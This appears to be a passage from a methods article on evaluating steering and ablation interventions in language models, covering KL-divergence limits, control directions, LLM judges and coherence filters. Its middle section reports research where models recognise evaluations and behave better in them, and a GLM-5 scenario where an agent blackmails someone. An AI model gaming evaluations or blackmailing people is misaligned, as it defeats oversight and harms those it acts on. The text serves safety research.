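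A team can get a more meaningful threshold by measuring changes that it already considers harmless. One familiar kind is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The documentation page llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, from a popular program for running language models, gives the divergences that this causes on Wikipedia text:

| Change | Mean KL divergence (nats) | Same most likely token |
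|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one 16-bit format to another | 0.000025 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit to 4-bit | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, 16-bit to 2-bit | 0.109 | 85.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit to 2-bit | 0.445 | 71.1% |

A KL divergence of 0.11 nats is about as large as the one caused by quantizing Llama 2 7B to a 2-bit format. Few people would call that change harmless, though the model remains usable for some purposes.

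The numbers in the table shouldn't be copied into a different study. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and compared KL divergence with how often the most likely token changed. Among pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked the two in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases when both came from the same model and the same text, and in 10.8% of cases across different models and texts.

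The team should therefore measure the divergence that harmless changes cause on its own model and neutral prompts, using the same code that will measure the intervention. It might run 8-bit and 4-bit copies, decide which it would accept as working normally, and record that copy's divergence as the limit before running the experiment. It should also test a copy it has broken on purpose, for example by steering much too hard, because a check that passes a broken copy is useless.

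A model can stay within a well-chosen KL limit and still be badly damaged. Felicio removed weights from Gemma-3-4B by two methods, matched at a divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of mathematics problems. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8. The most likely token changed about equally often with both methods, so the damage was apparent only from the accuracy results.

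Felicio prefers total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the earlier example of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), it is 0.2. Its average over positions was close to the share of positions where the most likely token changed (the median ratio was 1.05), so it is easier to interpret than a value in nats. Felicio's study mainly covers compression, and she warns that the relationship needs checking for other kinds of change, which would include steering and feature ablation.

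### A mean can hide a broken answer

Suppose the ablated model is nearly unchanged on 49 neutral prompts, with a divergence of 0.01 nats on each, and falls apart on the fiftieth, with a divergence of 5. The mean is

$$\frac{49 \times 0.01 + 5}{50} \approx 0.11$$

Tiwari and colleagues report the same value. Without the spread, we can't tell whether their mean comes from a small shift on every statement, or from a very large shift on a few and almost none on the rest.

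Real measurements can be this lopsided. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports tests of a compressed model whose divergence had a median of 0.056 nats, a mean of 0.164, a 99th percentile of 1.6 and a maximum of 28.2. These are divergences at single positions, so averaging within an answer can also hide a failure. A 500-token reply that breaks down only in its last ten tokens could still have an unremarkable mean.

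Felicio's measurements suggest that this depends on the text. In worked solutions to mathematics problems, most tokens are almost fully predictable, and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the divergence is spread more evenly. The highest values would therefore need a closer look for neutral prompts with short factual answers than for stories.

A better rule would limit both the mean KL divergence and the highest KL divergence on any single prompt. With a mean limit of 0.15 and a single-prompt limit of 1, the model in the example above would pass the mean limit but fail the single-prompt limit. The harmless copies can be used to set the single-prompt limit in the same way as the mean limit.

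Somebody should then read the changed model's own reply to each prompt over the KL limit, because the reply may differ only in its opening word. The team needs to define broken text in advance, or it will be tempted to excuse the failures of an intervention it likes.

### KL divergence and perplexity

Many studies check for damage with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts an existing text. It is $e$ raised to the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used a method called MEMIT to overwrite 1,000 facts at once in GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 17.80 to 17.90, or about 0.006 nats per token, but their plots of KL divergence showed that the edits had shifted the model's output distribution.

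One possible reason is that perplexity uses only the probability of the token that came next, so gains at some positions can cancel losses at others. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at each of two positions, and the edited model gives it 0.8 and 0.3125. The product is 0.25 for both models, so perplexity stays at exactly 2. If there were only two possible tokens at each position, the mean KL divergence would be 0.15 nats. KL divergence can't cancel this way because it is never negative.

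Benchmark accuracy has a similar weakness. *Prune, Don't Merge* counted the questions that a model started getting right and those it started getting wrong after compression, and found that a small net change in accuracy could hide many of both.

Cancellation probably isn't the main reason for the contrast in Holmov and colleagues' results, though. On text written by the unmodified model, the expected rise in log perplexity equals the KL divergence with that model as P. The two measures can also be close on Wikipedia text, which the model didn't write. In llama.cpp's tests of Llama 3 8B, they were 0.028 and 0.031 nats for the 4-bit copy and 0.448 and 0.445 for the 2-bit copy. They were proportionally further apart for the 8-bit copy, at 0.0004 and 0.0014.

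More likely, the measurements used different text. Holmov and colleagues don't state which prompts they used for KL divergence, and they give no numerical values. But the matching figure for another editing method, ROME, is headed "Test Set Performance", and the test set consists of prompts about facts they had edited. The edits are meant to change the model's predictions on them. If the divergence was measured on those prompts, the plots don't show whether MEMIT disturbed anything else. The 0.11 nats in the truth-probe study has the same limitation.

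As a coherence gate, KL divergence on neutral prompts has a practical advantage over perplexity because it uses the kind of answers the model normally gives and doesn't need a reference text. It also doesn't require assuming that a model is worse if it predicts Wikipedia less well. According to the llama.cpp page, fine-tuned models often have higher perplexity even though people rate their outputs as better. Perplexity can still quickly identify a model that has collapsed completely. For example, a single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to more than 21 million.

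## Control directions in SteerCheck and the GLM-5 blackmail tests

A steered model can pass a coherence gate even if its change in behaviour has nothing to do with the concept the researchers meant to steer. Researchers can test for this by steering with random or unrelated control directions, but the result depends on which directions they choose and how strongly they steer.

### Blackmail rates and a book on a shelf

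Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it would elsewhere. Claude's developer, Anthropic, has therefore steered models against evaluation awareness to see whether they misbehave more. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention evaluations much less often and in some cases raised its rate of misaligned behaviour.

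Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result from the model's system card. Steering against the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's talk of being in a test. The other evaluation-awareness vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. This is evidence that the effect is specific to that vector, but it was the only one of several intended vectors that stood out. A fair test would compare the largest effect among the intended vectors with the largest among an equal number of random ones.

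The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where an AI agent at a fictional company has a chance to blackmail someone. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary that its publisher labels as AI-generated. The team computed each vector as the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting texts, such as one describing an evaluation and one describing a deployment, and added it at all layers at once. It computed the control vectors the same way from unrelated contrasts, such as a woman placing a book on the bottom shelf versus the top shelf.

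The book vector reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced none, and the model's outputs often described the scenario as an evaluation. Increasing the steering strength did not always increase the effect, and sometimes reversed it.

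Smith gives no blackmail rates, sample sizes, steering strengths or grading method, so it is hard to judge how close the two effects were. The team also tested many control vectors. If the book vector was the most extreme of them, it overstates what a typical control does. The rank of the evaluation vector among all the controls, counting both signs of each, would be more useful.

The team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal models gaming evaluations, but wants more work before anyone is confident in the results. Smith also suggests that labs should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, because these vectors are not neutral. This seems like the wrong conclusion. If a vector about shelves changes the blackmail rate as much as a vector about evaluations does, the control has exposed a gap in the argument, and leaving out the control would hide that gap.

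There are several possible explanations. The book vector may happen to partly align with the evaluation vector, which the team could check by computing the cosine between them. The model may also be so close to switching between blackmailing and not blackmailing in this scenario that many kinds of steering change its choice. Or steering at every layer may let small disturbances build up. The team monitored scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions, to rule out a severe loss of ability. But Izawa and colleagues' MMLU results showed that a model can keep its benchmark scores while its prose deteriorates badly.

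Testing the vectors on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known would help. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not during deployment. A program can count type hints, so no judge is needed. If the book vector removed them as often as an evaluation vector did, the problem would be in the steering method and not just in the blackmail scenario.

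### Why a random vector may be too easy to beat

A purely random vector might have missed the problem on GLM-5. The discussion of *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* contains an example. The post's authors built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that a program would grade the answers, and the other said that a person would. A commenter repeated the experiment with a random (Gaussian) control and two variants of the original vector:

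| Vector, at strength +0.3 | Agreeableness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 19 |
| Original | 62 | 33 |
| Random | 78 | 24 |
| Variant: evaluator only | 68 | 42 |
| Variant: criterion only | 70 | 13 |

The random vector barely changed either score, which is some evidence that the original vector's effect depends on its direction. But the random control doesn't show which part of the contrast is responsible, and the two variants had opposite effects on power-seeking.

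Random directions are a weak comparison because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real vector in a high-dimensional space. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. If the real vector has a larger effect than random directions, this shows that it does more than an arbitrary vector would, but the same might be true of many meaningful vectors unrelated to the behaviour.

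### How SteerCheck builds and matches null directions

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares a steering direction with three families of null directions. Null directions are controls that show what steering would do if the intended concept made no difference. The paper's main test steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy at layer 28.

They start with pairs of examples, one candid and one sycophantic. For pair $i$, $d_i$ is the activation on the candid example minus the activation on the sycophantic one. The real direction is the average of all the $d_i$. They then generate 320 directions in each family:

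- **Isotropic** directions are random, with every direction in the activation space equally likely.
- **PCA-subspace** directions are random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised** directions use the same $d_i$ as the real one, but a coin flip for each pair decides whether to add or subtract its difference.

The PCA family tests whether any push along the directions in which the model's activations vary most would change the behaviour. The sign-randomised family uses the same examples and calculation, and is meant to remove only the consistent association with candour.

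Luo and colleagues adjust each direction's strength separately until the mean KL divergence from the unsteered model is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats over the first 16 tokens of replies to neutral prompts. They never look at sycophancy during this step, so they can't accidentally choose the strength that gives the real direction its best result. This procedure gives every direction approximately the same KL divergence, whereas a coherence gate only sets an upper limit.

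The outcome needs no judge. It is the change in the logit of the candid answer relative to the sycophantic one, averaged over 128 items. The p-value for each family comes from counting how many of its $B$ null directions do at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null directions that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

None of the 320 control directions did as well as the real one, so the p-value is 1/321, or 0.0031. Luo and colleagues correct for testing three families by tripling this to 0.0093, just below the limit of 0.01 they had fixed in advance. An earlier run with 100 directions per family couldn't have passed, because its lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.030. A study with five or ten random controls can therefore show that the controls had little effect, but it can't support a strict claim that the real direction is exceptional.

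### What the real direction beat

The real direction raised the average logit difference by 4.23, which multiplies the odds of the candid answer by about 69 on a typical item.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the real one | Corrected p | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
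| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real direction beat the first two families but failed against the third at the 0.01 level, though it would have passed at the more common 0.05. All four sign-randomised directions that did better had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real one, so they were nearly copies of it.

Random signs can produce near copies of the real direction because the pair differences share a component. In the extreme case where every $d_i$ is the same vector, adding some copies and subtracting others leaves a shorter version of that vector or its reverse, unless they cancel exactly. Adjusting the strength to reach the required KL divergence then makes up for the lost length, so the "null" direction becomes the real direction again, with its sign reversed half the time.

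Luo and colleagues measure how close a set of pairs comes to this case:

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

Here $u$ is the real direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is 1 if every pair difference lies along $u$, and close to 0 if the differences are nearly perpendicular to $u$. $A$ approximately equals the standard deviation of the cosines between the sign-randomised directions and the real one. In the main test $A$ was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the number of pairs cancels out of the approximation.

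The standard deviation of these cosines was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of layer and example set that they checked, though all 21 came from two related series of Qwen models. They therefore recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines with any control of this kind, which requires no further model runs.

Despite this overlap, the p-value from the failed comparison is still correct if, when there is no real association, either example in a pair was equally likely to have the "candid" label. But the failure is only weak evidence against the direction, because the overlap makes the control nearly a copy of it.

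We also learn little from a non-pass if no direction can pass the test. In a later study, Luo and colleagues ran the full test on directions that make a model continue English text in French, and these passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Directions for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek. All three passes became non-passes when the assumption that the signs are random was relaxed slightly.

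The full test also requires the direction to do well on the items it helps least. At least seven of the 128 items moved by 1.5 or more towards the sycophantic answer under the sycophancy direction, and the direction failed against all three families on this measure. The researchers had not established how often such a test would detect a good direction, so they treat the result as a failure to show that the direction is specific, not as evidence that it is unspecific.

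### Partial overlap with the real direction

The 960 null directions also show how the effect changes with distance from the real one:

| Average cosine with the real direction | Effect | Share of the real direction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real direction) | 4.23 | 100% |

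A direction with a cosine of 0.30 to the real one, or more than 70 degrees away, still had nearly three-quarters of the real direction's effect. It would typically have beaten all 320 isotropic directions, the best of which reached only 2.78. Beating random directions is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found *the* direction for a concept. If the pattern held for GLM-5, a modest overlap between the book vector and the evaluation vector could explain much of the blackmail result. But these measurements cover one behaviour in one layer of one model, and they pool families that differ in other ways.

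The isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real direction's 4.23. A random direction is as likely as its exact opposite, so if reversing a direction simply reversed its effect, the average would be near zero. The positive average suggests that disturbing this model tends to favour the candid answer, whatever the direction. This general shift towards candour seems to be much smaller along the line of the real direction, because reversing that direction gave −3.90, almost the exact opposite of 4.23. Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 would therefore not give the true effect.

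### Candour or disagreement

Outperforming null directions doesn't show what a direction represents. In the pairs used to derive this direction, the candid answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic answer with "Yes". The direction might therefore promote disagreement, or just the word "No", much as the features in Tiwari and colleagues' study might have promoted the word "True".

Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each in one version where the user states something false and another where the user is right. A direction for candour should help when the user is wrong and do no harm when the user is right. A direction for disagreement would also help when the user is wrong, but it would make the model contradict users who are right.

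SteerCheck tested two models with two ways of scoring the answers. All four combinations improved when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, the model did worse when the user was right, as one would expect from a general tendency to oppose the user. The exception was Qwen when scored on complete answer choices. When the user was wrong, only the scores behind its choices improved, while the number of correct choices fell from 51 to 50 of 64.

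### The human labels and the judge scores

Luo and colleagues then had the models write free text. Three people labelled 1,368 replies without knowing which direction had produced them. Of these, 768 came from the unsteered models, the real direction and its reverse, and the other 600 were sampled from the null directions. All three raters agreed on whether each reply was factually correct, but they split two to one on how 15 of the replies related to the user's position. High agreement was easy to reach because most replies were short and plainly correct.

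Steering DeepSeek produced 11 more correct replies out of 64 when the user was wrong, with a lower bound of about 3, and 2 more when the user was right. For Qwen the changes were 1 and 0. DeepSeek therefore passed the test in free text and Qwen failed it, whereas scoring complete answer choices gave the opposite result. A direction chosen from forced-choice results alone could easily have been the wrong one.

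People had labelled, on average, less than one null reply per direction and model, which was too few to compare the real direction with the nulls in free text. The comparison therefore relied on an LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, which labelled all 246,528 replies. A reply counted as good only if it was correct, relevant and coherent, took an appropriate position towards the user, and contained no refusals, repetition or other invalid output.

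| Share of replies judged good | Unsteered | Real direction | Reversed | Median of null directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.805 | 0.773 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.922 | 0.859 | 0.930 | 0.891 to 0.906 |

By these scores, the real direction did worse than a typical null direction in both models. For Qwen, the real direction produced 99 good replies out of 128 and the typical null direction produced 104, a difference that would be small even with a reliable judge. For DeepSeek, the judge found fewer good replies under steering, while people found more correct ones. Both findings could be right, because a reply had to be more than correct to count as good, but they give opposite impressions of the intervention.

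The judge had also failed a check against the human labels, with a macro-F1 of 0.562, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required. A label's F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For at least one of the main labels, the judge's F1 was 0, meaning it never applied that label correctly. People had marked 1,141 of the 1,368 replies as correct, so a judge that called every reply correct would be right 83% of the time but miss every change that matters here. The researchers treat the judge's scores as exploratory, and the scores should not be used to support claims about specificity.

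People judged 1,367 of the 1,368 replies coherent, even though the steered ones came from models with a neutral KL divergence of about 0.1 nats. This suggests that short text stays coherent at that level of steering, but almost every reply hit the 64-token limit before repetitive loops would normally become obvious.

### A large effect at almost no KL divergence

In an earlier sweep of steering strengths, Luo and colleagues found a case with a neutral KL divergence of only 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ nats and "a fit-head effect near 70.72". That divergence is about 300 times smaller than the one llama.cpp measured between two 16-bit formats of the same model, so the case would pass any reasonable KL gate.

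The paper doesn't define "fit head". It most likely means a small readout fitted to the model's activations to predict a behaviour score. Steering can raise such a score even if the model writes the same text, as with the activation classifiers discussed earlier. The size of the effect also depends on the scale of the readout's weights, so 70.72 can't be compared with the 4.23 above.

If that reading is right, the figure is mainly a warning that activation readouts can show a huge effect when the output has hardly changed. If the head measures something that affects the model's answers, the intervention is powerful on task prompts and has almost no effect on neutral ones. In both cases, passing the KL gate means that ordinary replies are nearly unchanged. It doesn't show that the intervention is weak on the prompts under study, that the text there is intact, or that any behaviour has changed.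 A very specific intervention ought to produce a near-zero divergence, so that result isn't suspicious in itself, but the team still has to read the outputs on the task prompts and measure the behaviour.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues went wrong in the opposite way. They trained directions for Qwen2.5 and increased their strength until the shift in the task score grew from about 4 to about 12. The model's answers still rarely changed. Only one run changed as many as 10% of them, and its KL divergence was 64.66 nats. At that level, the steered model gives almost no probability to the tokens the original would write, so a changed answer is not evidence about the concept.

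### Matching by length, by KL divergence and by damage

Researchers have to decide what a control should have in common with the real direction. They usually choose vector length. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, tested whether models notice when someone steers them, and scaled its 50 random vectors per model to the length of the real ones. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently. For small interventions, the KL divergence is approximately

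$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $c$ is the strength, $v$ the direction, and $F$ a matrix (the Fisher information) that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 for the real direction and 0.002 for a random one of equal length. At strength 1 the divergences are 0.1 and 0.001 nats, and the random direction needs ten times the strength to disturb the output as much. The random direction in Jalal-Kamali's study matched the real one in length and changed nothing, which could mean that the real direction was special or that the random one hardly affected the model at all.

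Matching by KL divergence removes this ambiguity, but it gives extremely large strengths to directions that barely affect neutral prompts. By the formula above, the direction with 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ nats would need about 1,100 times its strength to reach 0.1 nats, if the approximation held that far. Its effect on the task prompts would grow too. The matched strength also depends on the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the model.

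Neither method ensures that the control directions reduce the model's ability as much as the real vector does. This could matter a great deal in the blackmail scenario, because recognising a test takes some skill. A slightly damaged model might stop noticing the test and blackmail more often, which would look like successful steering against evaluation awareness. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* suggests using controls that harm performance as much as the real vector does, to separate a loss of evaluation awareness from a loss of intelligence. Another commenter doubts that researchers can measure all the ways such controls affect performance.

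| What the control matches | The question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Does an equally large push in another direction change the behaviour as much? | How far the output probabilities move |
| KL divergence on neutral prompts | Does a direction that disturbs ordinary replies equally change the behaviour as much? | Loss of ability, and damage on the task prompts |
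| Task damage | Does a direction that costs the model as much ability change the behaviour as much? | Abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, and changes in style |

Damage is also the hardest of the three to match. If steering lowers accuracy on 500 problems from 80% to 76%, the standard error of that 4-point loss can be as high as 2.6 points, so controls with different true losses would look alike. KL divergence varies smoothly with steering strength, so controls can be matched on it closely. A practical compromise is to match on KL divergence and report each control's length, benchmark scores and cosine with the real direction. For the GLM-5 result, it would be especially useful to have benchmark scores for the book and evaluation vectors at the strengths where their blackmail rates were similar.

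All of these controls can miss a vector that affects the right general area but not the intended concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested for this by steering towards rival ethical frameworks and scoring the replies on both. In OLMo and Qwen, the two vectors in a pair moved both scores in the same direction or left them unchanged, so steering towards one framework did not favour it over its rival. Average coherence and factual accuracy changed by at most a few hundredths of a point. A coherence gate would therefore have passed these vectors, and a random control would not have tested whether either vector was specific to its framework.

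## Filtering out incoherent text in a study of defensive training

If an intervention makes some of a model's outputs incoherent, researchers can remove them and calculate the rate of the behaviour from the rest. This does little harm when few outputs are removed, but when many are, the filtered rate can be misleading because the removed outputs might have shown the behaviour more or less often than the others.

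### Two defences and one judge

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Both methods push the model towards the trait during training and remove the push afterwards. Positive preventative steering adds a direction for the trait to the model's activations, while inoculation prompting adds text to the training prompts that tells the model to show the trait. A common explanation is that the push already accounts for the trait in the examples, so the model has less of it to learn. The researchers wanted to know whether the two methods work in the same way.

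For the study's main case, an "evil" persona, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 conversations full of malicious advice. Each model answered 20 questions ten times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 without a defence, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. The methods differed much more on a model that already had the trait. Compared with further training without a defence, preventative steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting by 0.7.

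Grant and colleagues also trained models on the same answers in capital letters so that they could compare the methods at similar strengths. Writing in capitals is a harmless habit that a selective defence should let a model learn. A program counted the capitals, so this step needed no LLM judge. At the chosen settings, the models wrote 50.8% and 54.8% of their letters as capitals, compared with 99.4% without a defence.

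GPT-4.1-mini also scored each answer's coherence, using a separate rubric for whether the answer is well formed and suits the question, regardless of its morals. (Bajwa and Poesio's judge had given both scores in one response.) The coherence score is needed because a model that produces nonsense can get a lower evil score than one that gives coherent answers. This happened when the researchers altered the training signal so that it always pushed activations away from the evil direction. A model trained for one pass through the data scored 0.5 for evil and 81.8 for coherence. One trained for three passes scored 0.0 for both, and its answers were strings of common words such as "are a a your is that to they to".

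Damage to a model's coherence doesn't always lower its trait score. When the researchers pushed the activations towards evil instead, the model scored 96.1 for evil and only 31.0 for coherence. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that one automatic grader called 1.7% of 120 degenerate outputs harmful, while another called 98.3% of the same outputs harmful.

### Checking the scores with other judges

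Grant and colleagues first compared five judge configurations on 3,200 answers from 16 arms of an earlier version of the study. Two used GPT-4.1-mini. One of these averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and the other took the single score the model wrote. The remaining three configurations used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

The five configurations ranked the 16 arms in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.968. GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient of the four models, scoring about 10 points below their median. On individual answers from the arms with middling scores, Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) was 0.857 across the five configurations, compared with 0.985 for repeated scores from a single judge.

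Llama-3.3-70B then re-scored 192,000 answers from the current version. The researchers checked every pair of arms that appeared in the same figure or table and differed significantly under GPT-4.1-mini. Of these 5,005 pairs, which they call orderings, 4,984 kept their direction under Llama and none significantly reversed. In the other 21, the two arms became too close to separate.

This is good evidence about which arm scored higher, but weaker evidence about the size of the difference. For evil, Llama's average for an arm was typically 8.3 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's, and up to 31.9 points higher for some arms with middling scores. In the worst case, an arm that GPT-4.1-mini scored at 33 would get about 65 from Llama. Against an undefended score of 92, the effect would shrink from 59 points to 27. The 5,005 orderings are also not independent, since the same arm appears in many pairs,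 and some pairs have scores so far apart that almost any judge would rank them the same way.

### Replacing the judge with random numbers

Many of the numbers in a paper don't depend on its judge, so they stay the same when researchers recalculate them with a second judge. Including them in a count of unchanged numbers inflates that count.

Grant and colleagues recalculated 3,142 numbers using Llama's scores. They then repeated the calculations, replacing each re-scored judgment with a random number, to find out which of the 3,142 a judge could change.

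| Kind of number | Count | Result with Llama's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged even by random scores | 1,849 | Uninformative about the judge |
| Average scores and percentages | 1,196 | Moved by a median of 3.4 points |
| Effects with a sign, and selections based on scores | 97 | 91 kept their sign or value |

The useful success rate is 91 of 97, or 94%. Counting the 1,849 unaffected numbers as successes too would have raised it to 99.7%. The six exceptions were differences within about two points of zero and one check that used fixed cutoffs, whose result a stricter judge is bound to change.

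Some of the 1,849 numbers depend on GPT-4.1-mini judgments that Llama never re-scored. Neither Llama's scores nor the random scores could affect these numbers, so they remain untested. The random check needs no further calls to a judge.

### Coherence thresholds of 50, 70 and 85

To test whether incoherent answers had affected the evil results, the researchers dropped every answer below a coherence threshold and recalculated the averages.

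| Minimum coherence | Orderings kept | Largest change in the main comparison | Largest change in any arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,969 of 3,970 (100.0%) | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 70 | 3,923 of 3,926 (99.9%) | 3.1 points | 31.2 points |
| 85 | 3,874 of 3,876 (99.9%) | 5.8 points | 43.5 points |

The main comparison holds up well. Its largest change was 5.8 points, while each defence had lowered the evil score by about 60. But the last column shows that the percentages are a poor guide to any one arm, because an arm's average can move by 43.5 points without changing many orderings if the other arms' averages are far enough away.

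The number of orderings also falls as the threshold rises. For evil, it drops from 3,994 without filtering to 3,970 at a threshold of 50 and 3,876 at 85. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but an arm with no coherent answers left has no average to compare, so some of the worst-damaged arms were probably left out. If so, the test excluded arms where filtering mattered most.

### Why coherence scores don't transfer between judges

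Judges agree much less about coherence than about evil. On the evil arms, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.83% of answers below 50 for coherence, while Llama scored 9.09% that low. In the pool of 3,200 answers, the number scored below 50 ranged from 1 (0.03%) to 229 (7.16%) across the five configurations. Cohen's kappa between any two configurations was never above 0.364.

Grant and colleagues therefore compare coherence only between arms scored by the same judge, and warn against comparing the values across papers. A rule such as "coherence of at least 50" removes different outputs depending on which judge's scores it uses. Still, their conclusions didn't depend on the choice of judge. When each judge's outputs were filtered by its own coherence scores, at least 99.1% of orderings stayed the same at every threshold.

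As with KL limits, a team that takes a coherence threshold from another paper should first test it on the team's own outputs, both normal and deliberately broken. If the judge rejects a tenth of the normal outputs, the threshold is too strict for that judge, even if it worked in the other paper.

### Detecting broken text without a judge

A program can catch some broken text by measuring how repetitive it is. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) used this approach in a study of steering with single neurons. Steering one neuron in Qwen3-4B made the model answer English questions in Chinese on all 12 test prompts. A program that looks for Chinese characters can detect this switch, but it would also count a response as successful when too much steering makes the model repeat the same few characters.

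For languages that put spaces between words, Liu measures the distinct-bigram ratio:

$$\frac{\text{number of different pairs of neighbouring words}}{\text{number of all pairs of neighbouring words}}$$

If a model writes the same four-word phrase ten times in a row, the text has 40 words and 39 pairs of neighbouring words, but only 4 of those pairs are distinct. The ratio is 4/39, or about 0.10, well below Liu's floor of 0.30.

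Chinese has no spaces between words, so the ratio is always 1.0 and therefore useless there. Liu instead uses character diversity, the number of different characters divided by the total number of characters. Three different characters repeated 20 times score 3/60, or 0.05. This measure would fail on English, because 500 letters of coherent English contain at most 26 different letters and also score about 0.05. When an intervention changes the language, each condition needs its own measure and floor. Both measures also fall as a text gets longer, because normal writing repeats common words and characters, so it is best to compare stretches of equal length.

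No single cutoff on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can separate normal text from both loops and scrambled text. Liu points out that entropy is low when a model is stuck in a loop and high when it produces scrambled text, with normal writing in between.

Length is also a poor measure of coherence. A minimum length would reject "7", the correct answer to "3+4=", but accept a repetitive loop that runs to the token limit. Liu found that a length rule could even reverse the results of a capability test by favouring long repetition over a clean short answer.

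The arithmetic example doesn't need a separate coherence check if researchers carefully choose which answer counts as a success. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when asked to add, so it answers "3+4=" with "3×4=12". Liu counted the exact product, which broken text is very unlikely to contain. If Liu had counted every answer other than 7 as a switch to multiplication, broken text would have counted as a success.

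Exact-match scoring can still fail on good text. In one test, Liu put worked multiplications in the prompt, and the steered model added long explanations to its answers. The score fell, although the model was still multiplying on all 12 prompts. In another run there seemed to be no effect, because the scoring program could read only one of the 12 baseline answers. Allowing longer outputs solved the problem. Researchers can catch such failures by counting the baseline outputs that their program can read.

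Diversity measures also miss incoherent text that isn't repetitive. Liu relies on the model always choosing its most likely next token, which makes the text repetitive in both kinds of collapse. But Grant and colleagues sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the word salad they print from the ruined model, over 90% of neighbouring word pairs are distinct, so it would easily pass Liu's floor. Liu also found fluent text that had drifted from the question, which these measures can't detect. A diversity measure is a good first filter for loops, but a person or a judge still has to check what passes.

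### When the filter removes the behaviour

A coherence filter can introduce bias if the judge gives lower coherence scores to answers that show the trait. Grant and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore an answer's morals, but their averages suggest that coherence and the trait weren't fully separate:

| Trait in the training data | Trait score: no defence | Trait score: inoculation | Coherence: no defence | Coherence: inoculation |
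|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.6 | 31.6 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| Sycophancy | 94.2 | 17.8 | 88.8 | 95.9 |
| Hallucination | 99.3 | 60.7 | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Pirate speech | 87.9 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| Spanish | 79.2 | 0.9 | 88.8 | 97.8 |
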